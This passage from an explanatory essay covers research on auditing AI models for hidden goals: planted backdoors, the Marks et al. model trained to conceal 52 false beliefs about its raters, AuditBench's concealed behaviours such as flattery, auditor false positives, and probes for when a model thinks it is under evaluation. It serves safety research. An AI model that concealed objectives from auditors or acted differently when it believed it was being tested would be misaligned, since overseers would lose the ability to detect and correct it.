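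In the worst case, the switch might escape any inspection. Aaronson describes a 2022 paper in which Goldwasser and colleagues argue that, for certain kinds of model, someone could plant a secret trigger that is as hard to detect as a strong code is to break. Other researchers have since found technical problems with the paper, and Aaronson thinks the matter needs more work. The argument concerns a trigger that someone hides deliberately. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would encrypt anything, though Aaronson suspects that networks may often behave as they do for reasons that nobody could work out from their parameters.

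### Audits of planted behaviour

To test how well inspection works, researchers can plant a secret in a model and ask other people to find it. In 2025, a group led by Samuel Marks trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what the automatic raters used in training prefer, and to act on them. One was that these raters give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The group then trained the model to conceal the beliefs. Four teams tried to work out its hidden objective, and three succeeded.

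*Diff Mining* (2026) reports a method that compares the words a model favours before and after such training. Applied to an openly available copy of the experiment, it found words connected with at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate". Which beliefs it revealed depended on the text the researchers ran through the model, so an auditor who used only one kind of text could have missed some. Spanish text brought out words for colours, because the model believed that raters like colour words in Spanish answers. Mathematics problems brought out a belief about how to write probabilities.

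Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained each model not to admit its behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

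| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| The same help, with the audited model writing the *user's* next message | 53.2% |
| The same help, with the opening words of the model's answer already supplied | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

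None of the three best tools looked inside the models. Two of them took a model out of the assistant role, in which it had learned to conceal its behaviour. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training in concealment. They made almost no difference on average with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigating agent sometimes used a helpful tool too little, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn that evidence into a correct guess. A more capable agent might therefore get more out of the same tools.

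Even with the best tool and ten guesses, the investigator found no correct answer in about 42% of the investigations. The researchers also knew there was something to find. The planted behaviours may differ from those that ordinary training produces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that the results of such audits can vary significantly with how the researchers implanted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool's success carries over to behaviour that arises by itself.

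An auditor can also make the opposite error and report a hidden goal where there is none. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers to direct questions about hidden behaviour from a model in which nobody had planted anything. It correctly concluded that nothing was hidden in only 8% of attempts. Usually it reported a vague aim such as keeping users engaged. If an auditor reports a hidden goal in 92% of systems that have none, its report can multiply the odds that a system has one by at most 1/0.92, or about 1.09, even if it never misses a real one. With two other sets of instructions, the auditor was correct about half the time, which would still leave a developer with many false alarms.

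### What an internal pattern stands for

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in the coin agent that appears in 5,000 images with a coin and never in 5,000 images without one. When they suppress the pattern, the agent stops going for coins. Their data fit two readings of the pattern equally well, "coin" and "coin in a level like the ones we examined." In the levels they left out, the agent might represent coins in some other way, or the same pattern might respond to something else. The natural reading, "coin," therefore projects from examined inputs to unexamined ones. The natural conclusion that the agent pursues whatever the pattern represents is also a projection, because the researchers tested suppression only in certain levels.

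The study by Donnelly and colleagues shows how easily such a reading can fail. They could tell from the section sign when their model took itself to be under evaluation, so they could check whether internal methods would have revealed this without the sign. They fitted or built each method on the original model, which had not yet learned about the sign. One probe scored 93% on a collection of reasoning problems, on the same scale as before, where guessing would give 50%. Testing on that collection alone would have suggested that the probe could detect when the model took itself to be under evaluation. But it scored 48% on real conversations, 49% on a collection designed to study the recognition of tests, and 44% on another set of prompts.

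The wording of the reasoning problems may explain the high score. Each problem began with "Answer" or "Make", and this first word almost determined whether the model would print the sign, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the wording. The other methods had the same weakness to a lesser degree. The best probe reached a median of 66% across the four collections, a method that translates internal activity into likely words reached 72%, and an AI model trained to answer questions about another model's activity reached 63%.

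These results may somewhat understate how well the methods work. The extra training could have changed how the model represents tests, and the section sign tracked whether a question looked like an exam question more closely than it tracked any suspicion about why someone was asking. The study also covered only one model. But a real grue-like goal would have no section sign to check the readings against, and it might depend on something subtler than whether a question looks like it came from an exam.

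Inspection can still narrow the possibilities. If a reading holds for many kinds of input, and steering along it changes behaviour in the expected direction each time, most of the simple alternatives are ruled out. Researchers can also trace where a pattern gets its information. If the coin pattern depends only on the patch of the screen around the coin, it can't respond to the length of the level or to who is running it. As long as the agent's movements depend on no other pattern, this rules out a class of grue-like goals, including versions that nobody has thought of. Researchers can check that condition directly in a small network whose connections they have traced. In a large language model, they have to sample the inputs and connections, and then judge whether the rest are similar.
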